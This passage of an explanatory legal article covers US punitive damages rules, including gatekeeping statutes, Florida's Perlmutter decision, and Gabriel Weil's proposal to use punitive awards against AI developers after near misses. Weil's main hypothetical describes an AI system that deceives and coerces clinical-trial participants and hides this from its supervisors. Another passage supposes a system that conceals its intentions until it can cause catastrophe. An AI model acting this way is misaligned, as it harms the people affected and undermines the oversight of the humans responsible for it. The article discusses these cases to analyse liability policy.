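# Proving and trying punitive damages claims in the United States: heightened standards, trial procedures and their use against AI developers

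## What punitive damages are and the steps a claim must pass

Punitive damages are money that a civil court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, in addition to compensation for the plaintiff's loss. Colorado and Texas call them exemplary damages. Most US states allow them, but only for conduct much worse than carelessness, and most now make them harder to win than ordinary damages.

### The tort suit and its two kinds of damages

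A person hurt by a company's product or conduct usually sues in tort. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or to property. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues whoever is responsible (the defendant) for money. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. In a products liability suit, the plaintiff must prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the seller was careless. Other torts, such as battery, require proof of intent.

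A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages for the harm suffered. A driver who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to someone's property owes the owner $3,000, and a person with bodily injuries can also recover for pain and suffering. Punitive damages are instead meant for deterrence and retribution, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in its 2003 decision in *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell*. Under that decision, courts must presume that compensatory damages have made the plaintiff whole, and add punitive damages only if the defendant's conduct was so reprehensible that compensation is not a sufficient sanction.

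The U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), which arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, traces the modern doctrine of punitive damages to two English decisions of 1763. In one, the court upheld a jury's award of £300 against a government officer, although £20 might have covered the injury. American courts had widely accepted the practice by the mid-nineteenth century. According to the *Exxon* opinion, a heavier award may be justified when the wrongdoing is hard to detect or when the plaintiff's loss is so small that few people would sue over it. Cutting corners for profit also makes the conduct more blameworthy.

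Tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case before legislatures began to write statutes. Federal courts hear many tort cases only because the parties come from different states, and in those cases they apply state law to the substance of the claim. In *Browning-Ferris Industries v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that in such cases state law determines whether the conduct deserves punitive damages and what a jury may consider in setting the amount, while federal law governs how federal judges review the verdict. The Due Process Clause of the Constitution forbids grossly excessive or arbitrary awards, but within that limit each state sets its own rules.

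A few states allow almost no punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court listed them in *Exxon* as the law stood in 2008, and legislatures and courts may have changed the law in some of those states since.

| State | Position in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Nebraska | Bars punitive damages entirely, under the state constitution |
| Louisiana, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Washington | Allow them only where a statute authorises them |
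| Michigan | Allows "exemplary" damages only as a form of compensation |
| Connecticut | Limits them to the plaintiff's litigation costs |

Whether a plaintiff can recover punitive damages depends on the type of claim as well as the state. Stern's *Punitive Damages* (1989), a research paper for the Nevada legislature, gives the general rule that a plaintiff cannot recover them for breach of contract unless the breach is also a tort. It also reports that most states' wrongful-death statutes, as courts then read them, allowed only compensatory damages. But Shearer's *Punitive Damage Awards, Caps, and Standards* (2003), a survey for the Connecticut legislature, found that Massachusetts allowed punitive damages only in wrongful-death cases.

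### How sure the jury must be, and of what

The conduct standard defines what a plaintiff must prove to qualify for punitive damages, and a separate rule, the burden of proof, sets how sure the jury must be.

American law uses three burdens of proof, which Shearer explains. Preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil burden, means that a fact is more likely true than not, or more than 50 percent likely. Clear and convincing evidence means that the fact is highly probable or reasonably certain. Beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal burden, means that the evidence leaves no doubt that a reasonable juror could hold. Most states require clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, a minority require only a preponderance, and Colorado alone requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

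Conduct standards are harder to rank because states use overlapping terms, including malice, oppression, fraud, wantonness, recklessness and gross negligence. Stern sorts the conduct into two types. In the first, the defendant wants to cause the harm or believes it is substantially certain to follow. In the second, the defendant knows, or should know, that harm is strongly probable and goes ahead anyway. The phrase "or should know" matters because some states allow punitive damages for recklessness only if the defendant saw a high risk and deliberately proceeded. The traditional definition of recklessness, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Exxon*, also covers a person who has all the facts but fails to see how dangerous they are, although a reasonable person would.

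A hypothetical case shows how the burden of proof and the required state of mind operate separately. Suppose a company's heaters start fires, and the plaintiff claims that managers knew of the fault and kept selling. A juror thinks it 60 percent likely that they knew. That is enough to prove knowledge by a preponderance of the evidence, but not by clear and convincing evidence. Suppose instead the juror is certain that the managers had the test results but failed to understand them. The managers then did not know of the danger, so under any burden of proof the claim fails in a state that requires conscious disregard of a known danger. It may succeed in a state that also punishes people who should have understood.

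States have combined burdens of proof and conduct standards in different ways, so a plaintiff's lawyer who knows only that a state uses "clear and convincing evidence" doesn't know what conduct must be proved. In Shearer's 2003 tables, Maryland was strict on both, requiring clear and convincing evidence of evil motive, intent to injure or fraud. South Carolina had the same burden but accepted reckless disregard. Rhode Island kept the ordinary burden but required willful, reckless or wicked conduct amounting to criminality.

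### Why the rules became stricter

States began tightening their rules on punitive damages around 1980. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Checks and Balances on Punitive Damages*, relying on a count by the legal scholar Michael Rustad, reports that 40 of the 45 states that recognised the remedy enacted at least one restriction between 1979 and the mid-2000s. States were especially active in the late 1980s. Stern records that between 1986 and 1988, ten states raised the burden of proof to clear and convincing evidence, three provided for a separate trial on punitive damages, and eight limited the amount.

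One motive was fear of large and unpredictable awards. Justice O'Connor made the best-known version of this complaint in her separate opinion in *Browning-Ferris*, where the U.S. Supreme Court let stand a $6 million punitive award on $51,000 of actual damages. She wrote that awards were "skyrocketing", noting that a decade earlier the largest award an appellate court had upheld in a products case was $250,000, and that courts had since upheld awards more than 30 times as high. She added that the threat of such awards was keeping new drugs and aircraft off the market, but for this she relied on a brief from drug manufacturers and a book critical of liability law. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, was troubled that the trial judge had given the jurors little guidance beyond telling them they could consider the defendants' character, their finances and the nature of their acts.

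Nineteen years later, with better data, the U.S. Supreme Court concluded in *Exxon* that the real problem with punitive damages was their "stark unpredictability." The justices found no marked increase in how often juries awarded them. The typical award was modest, with a median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 0.62 to 1 in one large study of state trials. But the mean ratio was 2.90 to 1, with a standard deviation of 13.81, because a small number of awards were enormous compared with the plaintiffs' losses. Judges' awards were somewhat lower and less variable than juries', with a mean ratio of 1.60 to 1 and a standard deviation of 4.54. The differences between awards did not seem to reflect differences in conduct. One Alabama jury had awarded $4 million in punitive damages, and another, on very similar facts, had awarded nothing.

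The other motive was that punitive damages look like criminal punishment without a criminal trial. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that they serve the same purposes as criminal penalties, yet defendants get none of the protections of a criminal proceeding. Stern describes how defendants had claimed those protections under the Constitution, invoking the ban on double jeopardy, proof beyond a reasonable doubt and the right not to testify against oneself. Courts refused each time because the suit was civil and the plaintiff a private person. In *Browning-Ferris*, the Supreme Court also held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines does not apply to awards between private parties. Statutes that raise the burden of proof give defendants some of the protection that courts refused to grant as a constitutional right. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court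 added a constitutional reason for states to act, warning that a system without proper standards for juries risks arbitrary punishment and may deny defendants fair notice of how severe it will be.

These two worries call for different remedies. A stricter burden of proof answers the complaint about criminal punishment and leads juries to punish fewer defendants, but it doesn't limit the size of an award once the plaintiff has met it. The *Exxon* majority doubted that better-worded instructions would fix the variation in award amounts and preferred a fixed ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

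### The case against the reforms

Opponents of further limits reply that punitive damages were never out of control. One such group, the Center for Justice & Democracy, argues that juries rarely award them and that about half of the awards are reduced, reversed or settled for less. *Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen and Harbacek, 2011), a Bureau of Justice Statistics study, supports the claim that awards are rare. It estimated that plaintiffs won 14,359 tort and contract trials in state courts in 2005 and received punitive damages in 700 of them, or 5 percent. The rate was 30 percent among winning plaintiffs who had asked for punitive damages, and 33 percent among those who were individuals suing businesses. The median award was $64,000, and about one in eight awards was $1 million or more.

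The figures have two weaknesses as evidence against reform. First, they come from 2005, after most states had already restricted punitive damages, so the reforms may have caused some of the rarity. Second, only about 3 percent of civil cases in the courts that Cohen and Harbacek examined ended in a trial. Nobody recorded how much the threat of punitive damages added to settlements in the rest, and that threat is a large part of what defendants complain about. Still, the *Exxon* majority also concluded from several decades of research that punitive awards are infrequent. This makes the strictest rules hard to defend as a response to frequent awards, and the better argument for reform is that a few verdicts are huge.

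Opponents also argue that private suits aid deterrence by catching misconduct that regulators miss. *State Farm* shows the appeal and limits of this argument. The Campbells, a Utah couple, sued their car insurer for refusing to settle claims against Mr Campbell, which left him facing a judgment far above his coverage. Their lawyer told the jury that insurance commissioners were "unwilling or inept at protecting people against abuses". Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation, partly because of testimony that the company would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. It accepted that the insurer deserved some punishment, but only for the conduct that had harmed the Campbells, whereas the Utah courts had punished it for business practices across the country.

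Punitive damages are now an issue for AI developers because they test their own systems for dangerous abilities, so someone injured by such a system may find company records showing that managers knew of the danger. Compensatory damages deter too little if the worst possible harm is more than the company or its insurers could pay for. The prospect of punitive damages after a smaller accident is one way to make the company take that risk into account beforehand.

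### The order of the steps

A claim for punitive damages against a company has to get through eight steps. Not every state imposes all of them.

1. The plaintiff must have suffered an actual injury that supports an ordinary tort claim.
2. In some states the plaintiff must show the judge evidence of serious misconduct before the complaint may ask for punitive damages at all.
3. The plaintiff must prove a culpable state of mind, such as malice or conscious disregard of a known danger.
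4. The plaintiff must attribute that state of mind to the company. Some states look to managing agents, meaning employees with real discretion over company policy, or to leaders who ratified the conduct by approving it afterwards.
5. The company may raise defences, for instance that the science was uncertain or that it followed the applicable regulations.
6. The evidence must meet the burden of proof, which in most states is clear and convincing.
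7. The court may divide the trial into phases (bifurcation), usually so that the jury decides on liability before it considers the punitive amount.
8. The jury, or in a few states the judge, sets the amount, and courts then review it.

These steps are in logical order more than chronological order. For example, the jury applies the burden of proof while deciding the defendant's state of mind.

The *Exxon Valdez* litigation went through most of these steps, although under federal maritime law, which is made by judges, rather than state law. Exxon admitted negligence, so injury was not in dispute. In the first phase of the trial, the jury had to decide whether the company and the tanker's captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had been reckless. Hazelwood had relapsed after treatment for alcoholism, and witnesses said he drank at least five double vodkas before sailing. He left the bridge two minutes before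 a turn that only he was licensed to oversee. The parties disputed whether Exxon's management knew of the relapse, but the jury did not have to settle that. The judge had instructed it that a managerial employee's recklessness counts as the company's own, and Exxon did not dispute that Hazelwood was a managerial employee. The U.S. Supreme Court later divided equally on whether the instruction was correct, so it stood but set no precedent.

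The second phase fixed compensation for the commercial fishermen at $287 million. In the third, the jury set punitive damages of $5,000 against Hazelwood and $5 billion against Exxon. Thirteen months after the verdict, Exxon argued that the Clean Water Act's own penalties ruled out punitive damages. The courts rejected this argument, but the court of appeals cut the award to $2.5 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court then limited it to $507.5 million, equal to the total compensatory damages as the trial court had calculated them.

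## The need for an actual injury, and claims over near misses

A plaintiff cannot sue for punitive damages alone, because they are an addition to a successful tort claim. Someone who proves that a company behaved outrageously, but not that it wronged her, recovers nothing. This rule makes little difference to a plaintiff with serious injuries. It matters much more after a near miss (an incident that caused limited harm but could have become a catastrophe), because most of the harm the conduct risked never happened.

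### How much injury each state requires

California Civil Code § 3294 lets a plaintiff recover punitive damages "in addition to the actual damages". The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Kizer v. County of San Mateo* (1991) that a plaintiff cannot recover punitive damages without actual damages. Colorado's statute, § 13-21-102, has nearly the same wording, but it also ordinarily caps exemplary damages at the amount of actual damages, so the award for a small injury will be small even if the danger was great.

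Section 41.004 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code expressly bars exemplary damages when a plaintiff wins only nominal damages, the token sum (often one dollar) that a court awards when a defendant has violated someone's rights without causing a provable loss.

Some other states accept nominal damages as a basis for punitive damages, at least for certain torts. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company hauled a mobile home across a Wisconsin couple's snow-covered field after they repeatedly refused permission. The jury awarded $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld both. But the claim was for intentional trespass, which is a legal wrong even if the land is unharmed. Negligence requires actual harm, so a person whom a careless company endangered but did not hurt cannot recover even nominal damages for negligence.

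### Why exposure to a risk rarely counts

Plaintiffs have argued that the risk itself is an injury. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997), a pipefitter had worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. His experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at between 1 and 5 percent, but he had no symptoms. He sued under the federal statute that covers railroad workers, seeking damages for his fear of cancer and the cost of future medical checks. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim for distress because he was not ill, and refused to let him recover the cost of the checks as a lump sum. The justices worried that liability would have no clear limit because millions of people had been exposed to similar substances.

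State courts disagree about whether people exposed to toxic substances can recover the cost of medical monitoring before they fall ill. Courts in New Jersey and West Virginia have allowed it, while the highest courts of Michigan and New York have refused to recognise such a claim without a present injury. In *Perrine v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours* (2010), however, West Virginia's highest court held that a monitoring claim cannot support punitive damages.

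Medical monitoring claims would also be a poor fit for most AI near misses. Someone who has breathed asbestos needs scans because disease may still develop, but someone briefly endangered by an AI system usually has no possible illness for a doctor to monitor.

### What a jury may do with harm that did not happen

Once a plaintiff has proved some injury, potential harm can affect the punitive award. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, a large oil and gas company, had agreed to pay Alliance 22 percent of the revenue from a tract in West Virginia. It then bought a worthless deed to the same tract and sued over a title problem it knew was imaginary, hoping to lower the royalty. Alliance's actual damages were the $19,000 it spent defending the suit. The jury added $10 million in punitive damages, about 526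 times as much.

The Court upheld the award, but no majority agreed on the reasons. Three justices relied on the millions of dollars potentially at stake and on TXO's bad faith, wealth and pattern of similar frauds. Alliance estimated the tract's total income at between $22.5 million and $37.5 million, which would have made its royalties roughly $5 million to $8 million. The award looks much less extreme when compared with that potential loss.

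Later decisions limited what else a jury may consider. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an insurer's lawful conduct in other states could help show how deliberately it had acted, but only if that conduct had a connection ("nexus") to the specific harm the plaintiff suffered. Under this rule, a plaintiff suing an AI developer probably could use records showing that managers ignored the fault that injured her, but records of an unrelated safety lapse in another product would be much harder to justify.

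In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker, had died after the company deceived him about the danger of smoking. His widow's lawyer asked the jurors to think of how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon, and they awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages on top of $821,000 in compensation. The Court set aside the punitive award. The company had no chance to show, for example, that some of those other smokers knew the risk, and the jurors could only guess how many victims there were or how badly each had suffered.

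Jurors may still consider danger to the public when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was. Under *Williams*, a lawyer may argue that conduct posed a grave risk to the public even if it hurt nobody else. But jurors cannot add a sum for harm to strangers. The Oregon courts had doubted that anyone could follow this distinction, and the Supreme Court answered that states must guard against confusion wherever the risk of it is significant. The Court also explained that the potential harm it had weighed in cases such as *TXO* was potential harm to the plaintiff.

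### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to change these rules. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), he proposes making developers pay in advance for catastrophes after which nobody could collect damages. Courts could award punitive damages for this purpose in smaller cases arising from the same danger, even if no human had acted with malice or recklessness.

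Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its human supervisors. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic loss is $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages.

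The result depends heavily on the assumed probability and size of the catastrophe. If the cause of the same $10 million of injuries had instead carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, the expected harm that compensatory damages would never reach would be $1 billion ($10 trillion divided by 10,000). Weil would add that $1 billion to the $10 million.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the sum among plaintiffs:

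S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm too large to compensate. CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. The last fraction measures how closely this kind of injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of EP across all the compensable harms. In the $1 billion example, a plaintiff with $1 million of the $10 million in injuries would receive $100 million in punitive damages if her injury were of average relevance, and $50 million if it were half as relevant.

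The $1 billion award in the example matches the catastrophic risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had one chance in ten, the developer faced expected punitive damages of just $100 million when it deployed the system, and the award would have to be $10 billion to match the risk. The formula gives $10 billion if CT is the compensable harm expected in advance, which is then $1 million. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which brings the award back to $1 billion. The larger award would be about the most that current insurance policies cover, which Weil put at roughly $10 billion in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast.

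### The older multiplier for undetected harm

Weil's argument extends an older economic theory of punitive damages. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, explains the usual calculation, which divides the harm by the probability of punishment. A company with a one-in-four chance of being held liable should pay four times the harm. If the harm is $10 million, it should pay $40 million, of which $30 million is punitive.

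Under both approaches, the amount depends on how far compensation falls short, not on the defendant's wickedness. Calandrillo (2012) therefore sees no economic justification for requiring morally reprehensible conduct, and warns that huge awards for merely offensive behaviour can deter too much. The multiplier covers injuries that people suffered but the company escaped paying for, and researchers can sometimes estimate their number from medical records or insurance claims. Weil's sum, by contrast, covers a loss that nobody has suffered, so there are no past cases to count.

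Courts have not adopted even the older theory. In *State Farm*, the Utah courts used similar reasoning, citing the insurer's tiny chance of punishment, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. *Williams* is a further obstacle because it treats victims who never sued as strangers to the case. Colby (2008) asked in the *Yale Law Journal* whether the decision meant "the end of law and economics" in this field. Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to follow him when they had not followed the much more prestigious Polinsky and Shavell.

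### Objections from precedent and the Constitution

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that Weil's use of punitive damages is unprecedented, may violate the Due Process Clause and would require a change across all of tort law. Weil concedes much of this. He told AXRP that courts probably won't drop the malice or recklessness requirement, although state courts could, and he thinks litigants should ask them to. He puts more hope in legislation, though he acknowledges that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He expects better odds if politicians come to consider harsher measures, such as a ban on training the largest models. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil would present the proposal again.

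A plaintiff who can prove conscious disregard of a known danger doesn't need the malice requirement to change. But she still needs a court to award punitive damages for harm that did not happen and would have fallen mostly on other people, and a state statute cannot override the Constitution on that point. Weil replies that a statute would at least give companies advance notice, which is one of the Supreme Court's concerns.

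Notice alone is unlikely to be enough, because *Williams* also rested on the defendant's inability to answer strangers' claims and on the jury's need to speculate. After a near miss, the concern about strangers' claims is weaker, since no one else was injured and the company has no separate cases to contest, but the concern about speculation is stronger. A developer could also cite *State Farm*, which bars awards based on other parties' hypothetical claims, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Tightens Limits on Punitive Damages*. The Supreme Court has not decided a case about an unrealised catastrophe, but its reasoning favours the developer.

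Nearly all of Weil's award is at risk. Suppose 100 people share the $10 million of injuries, and all of them would have died in the catastrophe. U.S. agencies value a life at around $10 million, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is worth $1,000 per person, or $100,000 for the group. The remaining $999.9 million represents danger to other people. *TXO* offers the award only limited support, because the company there was trying to inflict the larger loss on the plaintiff, whereas the developer's catastrophe would have been an unlikely accident.

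The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is a separate obstacle. In *State Farm*, the Court considered single-digit ratios more likely to satisfy due process, and Weil's award would be 100 times the compensation. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a scholarly essay on the decision, criticizes the Court for never explaining why compensatory damages are the right comparison. The criticism is fair, especially where compensation reflects so little of the danger, but lower courts must still follow the decision. If near-miss evidence persuaded a jury to award nine times the compensation, the plaintiffs would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than a tenth of what Weil's method requires.

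### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised, to vary widely and to miss much of the available information. He adds that such unpredictable awards might make good lawyers a safer investment for developers than safety work. In the example, the award would be $1 billion if the court accepted one expert's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but $10 million if it accepted another's estimate of 1 in a million.

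Weil suggests using tests of the AI system to narrow the range. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it and the probability that a capable system would take it. Multiplying the two probabilities by the size of the loss, then adding the results for all the routes, would give a minimum for the expected harm. Evaluators would have to judge the risk from what the developer knew or should have known at the time. The later accident could help them choose which routes to examine, but they should not raise their estimates because it happened.

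He also replies that regulators need risk estimates too, and must make them before anything has gone wrong. A jury, by contrast, would know how the system had failed and could hear experts from both sides. In the AXRP interview he added that the estimates can be rough as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect.

This argument is sound for deterrence if there are enough cases for the errors to average out. It is a weaker answer to the constitutional problem, because courts review each award separately for arbitrariness. A company that has to pay $1 billion gains nothing if another jury's estimate was too low.

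### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) that his method also fails if the danger never produces a smaller accident. A system capable enough to hide its intentions might do nothing suspicious until it could cause enormous harm, and a developer who expected this would have little reason to fear a near-miss lawsuit. Courts could not simply raise the award to compensate, because if the chance of a near miss were one in a thousand, punitive damages in the example above would have to be $1 trillion.

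Weil points out that near misses need not occur, as long as developers think them likely enough to take precautions. He admits that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The elasticity terms in his formula are meant to limit this by directing the largest awards to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. They can't help if no such accident happens, so he also wants legislatures to require more liability insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities, so that an insurer would examine the risk before deployment.

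Trout would have the government provide the coverage instead. Developers would pay a mandatory fee for each training run above a certain size, based on a regular survey of experts about the risk. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the other respondents had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. Developers would take part in the survey but have an obvious reason to understate the danger, so Trout would fill most of the panel with independent experts and might exclude a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The fee would still depend on uncertain estimates, but the government could collect it without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

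## Getting permission to plead punitive damages

A plaintiff begins a lawsuit by filing a complaint, which states what the defendant did and what the plaintiff wants the court to order. Many states allow the first complaint to ask for punitive damages, but gatekeeping statutes in Florida, Colorado, Minnesota and several other states forbid it. A plaintiff in those states must first sue for compensation alone, then show the judge evidence of serious misconduct and ask permission to add the punitive claim.

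That evidence can be hard to get early in a case. Plaintiffs usually learn what a company's managers knew through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can require the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

### Florida's gate

Under § 768.72 of the Florida Statutes, *Pleading in civil actions; claim for punitive damages* (2023), a plaintiff must make "a reasonable showing by evidence" that she has grounds for punitive damages before pleading them. If she includes the claim in her first complaint, the judge must strike it, even if her evidence is strong. She therefore starts with an ordinary claim and uses discovery to look for proof of misconduct. The statute requires courts to read the discovery rules liberally for this purpose, but she may not yet ask about the defendant's wealth.

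The plaintiff then files a motion to amend her complaint. She can rely on evidence already in the court record or proffer more, which means telling the judge what further evidence she has. In a case before a Florida District Court of Appeal (2023), a company had supported its motion with deposition testimony, affidavits and emails, but the trial judge refused permission without explaining why. When the defendant is a company, the evidence must also tie the misconduct to the company itself or to its officers, directors or managers.

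In Florida, whoever loses the motion can appeal immediately, before the case is over. This is called an interlocutory appeal, and *In re Amendment to Florida Rule of Appellate Procedure 9.130* (2022) made it available to both sides. Previously, a defendant could get only a limited form of early review, and a plaintiff who lost had to wait for the final judgment. Justice Labarga, dissenting alone, expected losing parties to appeal in most cases and feared that injured people would give up good punitive claims to avoid the delay. He noted that a 2018 survey had found no other state with such a rule. He thought the majority was mainly concerned about the privacy of defendants' finances, which a confidentiality order could protect.

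### Whether the trial burden applies at the gate

A plaintiff seeking punitive damages in Florida must prove the misconduct at trial by clear and convincing evidence. The state's appeal courts disagreed about whether a judge should consider this burden when deciding if the plaintiff may plead the claim. In June 2026 the Florida Supreme Court unanimously held in *Perlmutter v. Federal Insurance Company*, in an opinion by Chief Justice Muñiz, that the judge should not consider it at that stage.

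The case arose from a feud in a Palm Beach community. Harold Peerenboom sued Isaac and Laura Perlmutter for defamation, claiming they had organised a hate mail campaign against him. They countersued, alleging that he and an insurance company's lawyer had used a sham deposition to collect their DNA, and that he had later bullied a laboratory into falsely matching Laura's DNA to the mail. The trial judge let the Perlmutters add punitive claims, but the Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed. It considered both sides' evidence and asked whether a reasonable jury could find misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. It concluded that the Perlmutters' case depended on inferences drawn from other inferences.

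The Florida Supreme Court rejected both parts of that test. A judge should look only at the claimant's evidence and ask whether a reasonable person could conclude from it that the defendant committed intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Muñiz compared § 768.72 with Florida's statute on punitive claims against nursing homes, which the legislature rewrote in 2014 to call for evidence from both parties and to mention the clear and convincing burden. The legislature did not make those changes to § 768.72, so the court declined to read the requirements into it.

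The difference matters most when the evidence of knowledge is circumstantial. Suppose a plaintiff has an email in which a manager was sent the results of a failed safety test, but no proof that he opened it. A reasonable person could conclude that he read it and knew of the danger. It's less clear that a jury could find this highly probable. The Fourth District would have considered an affidavit in which the manager swore that he was on leave that week, but under *Perlmutter* the judge must ignore it until later in the case.

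Plaintiffs can still lose under the easier test. Muñiz cited six recent decisions in which appeals courts applied similar tests and blocked punitive damages claims.

The court sent the case back to the Fourth District to decide under the new test whether the Perlmutters may claim punitive damages. The court's opinion would become final only after the time for requesting a rehearing had passed and the court had ruled on any request. The appeals began in 2022, so by the time of the ruling the parties had spent about four years on whether the Perlmutters could plead the claim, which is the kind of delay Labarga predicted.

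### Colorado and four other states

Colorado sets both the earliest time for the motion and the proof it requires. Under § 13-21-102(1.5) of the Colorado Code, *Exemplary Damages* (2022), the plaintiff must wait to file until both sides have exchanged initial disclosures, the basic information about witnesses and documents that court rules require near the start of a case. She must then offer "prima facie proof of a triable issue", meaning enough evidence for a jury to find in her favour if nobody contradicted it. After that, the judge may allow more discovery on exemplary damages. The legislature added these requirements in 2003, and Colorado Statutes' *Exemplary damages* (2026) lists no amendment since.

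Colorado's statute doesn't require a plaintiff to seek permission as soon as the disclosures are complete. If her evidence is weak, she can gather more through ordinary discovery first, within the judge's deadlines. She has no reason to seek records of the defendant's wealth, because Colorado does not let a court consider income or net worth when it sets exemplary damages.

Minnesota (§ 549.191), Missouri (§ 510.261), Idaho (§ 6-1604) and Illinois (735 ILCS 5/2-604.1) also bar plaintiffs from seeking punitive damages in the first complaint. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2012) explained that a judge in Minnesota must grant permission once the plaintiff supplies prima facie evidence. According to court decisions collected under Minnesota Statutes' *§ 549.191* (2025), the judge does not consider challenges to that evidence. The Illinois rule applies only to negligence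 and product liability claims over bodily injury or property damage. The Missouri, Idaho and Illinois rules given here are as of 2024 and may have changed since.

| State | When the plaintiff may ask | What she must show | May the defendant answer with evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | After filing the suit | Prima facie evidence, with affidavits | No |
| Missouri | At least 120 days before the final pretrial conference, or before trial if there is none | Evidence from which a jury could reasonably find the required misconduct by clear and convincing evidence | Yes |
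| Idaho | Before trial, at a hearing | A reasonable likelihood of proving enough at trial to support an award | Yes, and the judge weighs the evidence |
| Illinois | Up to 30 days after discovery closes | A reasonable likelihood of proving enough at trial to support an award | The statute requires a hearing but is silent on this |

Missouri's requirement for pleading punitive damages is the hardest of the four to meet. Its statute expressly includes both features that the Florida Supreme Court refused to read into § 768.72.

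### The defence's case for the gates

Defendants care about permission requirements because a punitive claim affects a case long before any verdict. Bullard and Wetterstrom (2023), in *Federal courts open the gates to Minnesota punitive-damages claims*, write that the threat of punitive damages raises the financial stakes, endangers the defendant's reputation and often creates "intense pressure to settle". Before Florida adopted its requirement in 1986, a plaintiff could plead punitive damages first and look for evidence afterwards. The Florida Supreme Court had warned in *Tennant v. Charlton* (1979) that plaintiffs could use unlimited discovery of a defendant's finances to force settlements in cases with no factual basis for punitive damages.

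Business groups made similar arguments in *Perlmutter*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wanted judges to weigh both parties' evidence against the clear and convincing standard. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that a strict test would protect defendants from broad and invasive discovery until the plaintiff had substantiated the claim. Muñiz answered that defendants can still seek summary judgment, in which a judge rejects a claim before trial because the evidence could not support it. But that usually comes after most of the discovery, when the company has already borne much of the cost and pressure.

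In California, a plaintiff can generally ask for punitive damages in her first complaint without the court's permission, as long as she alleges specific facts and doesn't merely call the defendant malicious. But under Civil Code § 3295(c), she needs a court order before getting discovery of the defendant's financial condition or its profits from the wrongdoing. The judge reads affidavits from both sides and must find a "substantial probability" that she will win the punitive claim. In *Jabro v. Superior Court* (2002), a California appeal court interpreted this to mean that she is very likely to win. This test is much harder to meet than Florida's, but a plaintiff who fails it keeps her punitive claim and can continue to investigate what the company knew.

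The California rule addresses the complaint about financial privacy well. It does less to reduce settlement pressure, because the defendant faces the punitive claim from the day the plaintiff files. Whether a state needs to require permission to plead punitive damages therefore depends mostly on how often plaintiffs make baseless punitive claims to extract money, and the groups that want stricter requirements have the burden of showing that this is common.

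### How federal court can remove the gate

Federal courts follow their own procedure even when state law governs the substance of a claim, and a gatekeeping statute has elements of both. In the leading case, a customer had paid $2 more for a printer cartridge and 30 cents more for labels in Office Depot's catalogue than the company charged in its store. She sued in federal court in Florida on behalf of some 39,000 customers and asked for $10 million in punitive damages. The trial judge struck that request because she had not obtained permission under § 768.72, then dismissed the suit because the remaining claims fell short of the $75,000 that a federal court requires in a case based on state law.

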